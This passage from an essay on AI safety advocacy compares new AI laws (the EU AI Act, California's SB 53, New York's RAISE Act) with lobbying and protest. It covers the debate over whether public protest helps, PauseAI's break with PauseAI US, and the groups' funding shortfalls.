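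### From promises to legal duties

Some of what companies promised in Seoul has become law:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
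| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the day of deployment | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law closes the gaps that made the case against Google so hard to prove. It sets a deadline for the report. It also defines deployment as making a model available to others, unless this is mainly for development or testing, so a company cannot avoid the duty by calling a public release "experimental". The largest developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. European companies' detailed reports go mostly to regulators rather than the public. None of the three laws requires a pause in AI development.

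Legislators and professional advocates deserve more credit than protesters for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before PauseAI existed, and Transformer credits the Act's testing and transparency rules to safety advocates working within regulatory bodies. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024 and appointed a group of experts, whose recommendations on transparency Wiener built into SB 53 in July 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before PauseAI's protest at DeepMind. Late safety reports may have helped persuade lawmakers that voluntary promises were not enough, but journalists had exposed the delays before anyone protested about them.

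PauseAI may have played a small part in protecting these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht attributes the result to popular opposition channelled by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn. PauseAI also campaigned against the proposal, but Leicht writes that its contribution "paled dramatically" next to Bannon's. Leicht is a critic of PauseAI and may be underrating it, though Bannon clearly had far more influence over Republican senators.

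In Britain, lobbyists have gained more support from politicians than protesters have. ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), 125 of them had signed its statement calling superintelligence an extinction risk and seeking binding rules on the most powerful AI. Two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment followed. PauseAI UK asked for much less in its letter to Google, which had 60 signatories when it was published. Neither campaign has produced a British law.

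### Does public protest spoil quiet work?

Many people who work on AI safety would rather persuade companies and officials in private than protest. They can point to the EU's rules, the British testing institute and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as successes. But such gains can be undone quickly, as when President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office.

In September 2025, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the fullest case against a popular movement. He thinks politicians take public worry about AI seriously because it looks spontaneous. If wealthy donors build a movement, opponents can call all of that worry manufactured, even the part that would have existed anyway. He also expects protesters' worst moments to damage the experts who share their concerns. He accepts that moderate groups can benefit from radicals, but only while the public sees the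 two as clearly separate, which he thinks is unlikely when the same donors pay for both.

He also argues that useful AI policy changes with the technology, but a movement can't easily drop a demand it has marched for. If a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10^25 operations, he writes, its demand "would basically be unworkable today". PauseAI adopted both demands. He predicts that labour, environmental and anti-technology causes will take over, and recommends small groups with narrow aims instead.

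PauseAI replies that politicians have already heard good arguments but haven't heard from voters. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group that she agreed with it but needed more public support. ControlAI's results are consistent with this explanation, since 125 parliamentarians signed a statement and the government still passed no law. But the results could also mean that ministers will not risk losing investment, however many people write to them.

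PauseAI says that a movement needs one simple request, but that it would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. That flexibility is hard to reconcile with Joseph Miller's wish to keep the demand hard to abandon. Both aims are reasonable, but PauseAI cannot fully achieve both.

Some critics think a pause is the wrong thing to ask for. In the discussion started by Eevee's *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), one participant argued that nearly all regulation slows AI down, so campaigners should prefer rules that also achieve something else, such as compulsory safety tests or a register of chips. Elmore responds in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that pressure for a pause also makes smaller measures easier to pass, and that critics wrongly treat anything short of a treaty as failure. If she is right, her group should be able to name measures that this pressure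 helped to pass. The best candidate is the Senate vote of July 2025, in which PauseAI played a small part.

Both sides fear polarisation. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI must "at all costs" avoid becoming a partisan issue like climate change. So far American voters have not divided neatly along party lines. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, neither a majority of Trump voters nor a majority of Harris voters supported fast development with minimal regulation on any issue. The protests could still change this, because most partners in October's National Walkout were progressive groups, and Republican politicians may find it easier to dismiss a demand that comes mainly from their opponents.

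### PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US

The quarrel over tone divided the organisers. In 2026 PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters that the group no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, which it considered incompatible with its commitment to non-violence. PauseAI had made a related case in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

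Elmore has written that it is "wrong to work for the AI companies" and wrong to defend them. She has also compared the possible prosecution of AI developers to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Participants in the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* disagreed about whether such statements help. Her defenders argued that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that harsh criticism makes room for milder criticism. One critic replied that safety researchers inside companies could give PauseAI valuable evidence, but were unlikely to help people who wanted to put them on trial.

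Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties", though he did not endorse every reason it gave. Several others found the stated principle absurd, because a movement that accuses companies of breaking promises must be able to call someone untrustworthy. The practical case for the split was stronger. One supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed the whole movement approved of Elmore's approach.

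The radical flank experiments don't settle the matter, because they found that radical tactics help moderates, and harsh language about individuals differs from a blockade. The findings do at least suggest that PauseAI should break cleanly with PauseAI US if it wants to look moderate by comparison, though their shared name makes this difficult.

### Whether to fund them

The groups are small and short of money. PauseAI US had three staff and projected a budget of $440,000, according to Elmore, who hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. PauseAI's international organisation said that summer that it would run out of money in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to run paid campaigns as well. It could fund its British branch only until the end of June, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Leading the Future, a network of political funds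 that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, started with more than $100 million.

Elmore blames politics for the shortage. She wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy, long one of the largest funders of AI safety work, would not support her group "for political reasons". A participant in the discussion of the split said that another important donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had stopped funding any advocacy. These accounts come from one side, and funders may also have doubted that the protests worked or worried about the harm that Leicht describes.

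Elmore gave no figures when a reader asked what her group had achieved and at what cost. She complained instead that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss them. Her point about turnout is fair, but a donor choosing between PauseAI US and ControlAI would still want an answer. First-hand experience persuades some sceptics. One person who attended PauseAI's training conference wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) that the group's strategy was more reasonable than they had expected.

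The best argument for funding the groups is their readiness to respond to future events, more than their past results. PauseAI argued in mid-2026 that some event would suddenly alarm the public, and that only an existing movement could make use of it. Coxon's resignation tested this within months. PauseAI UK protested within days and gained many new supporters that autumn. The protesters can't claim credit for the alarm, which came from inside Anthropic, but without an existing group the new supporters might have had nothing to join.
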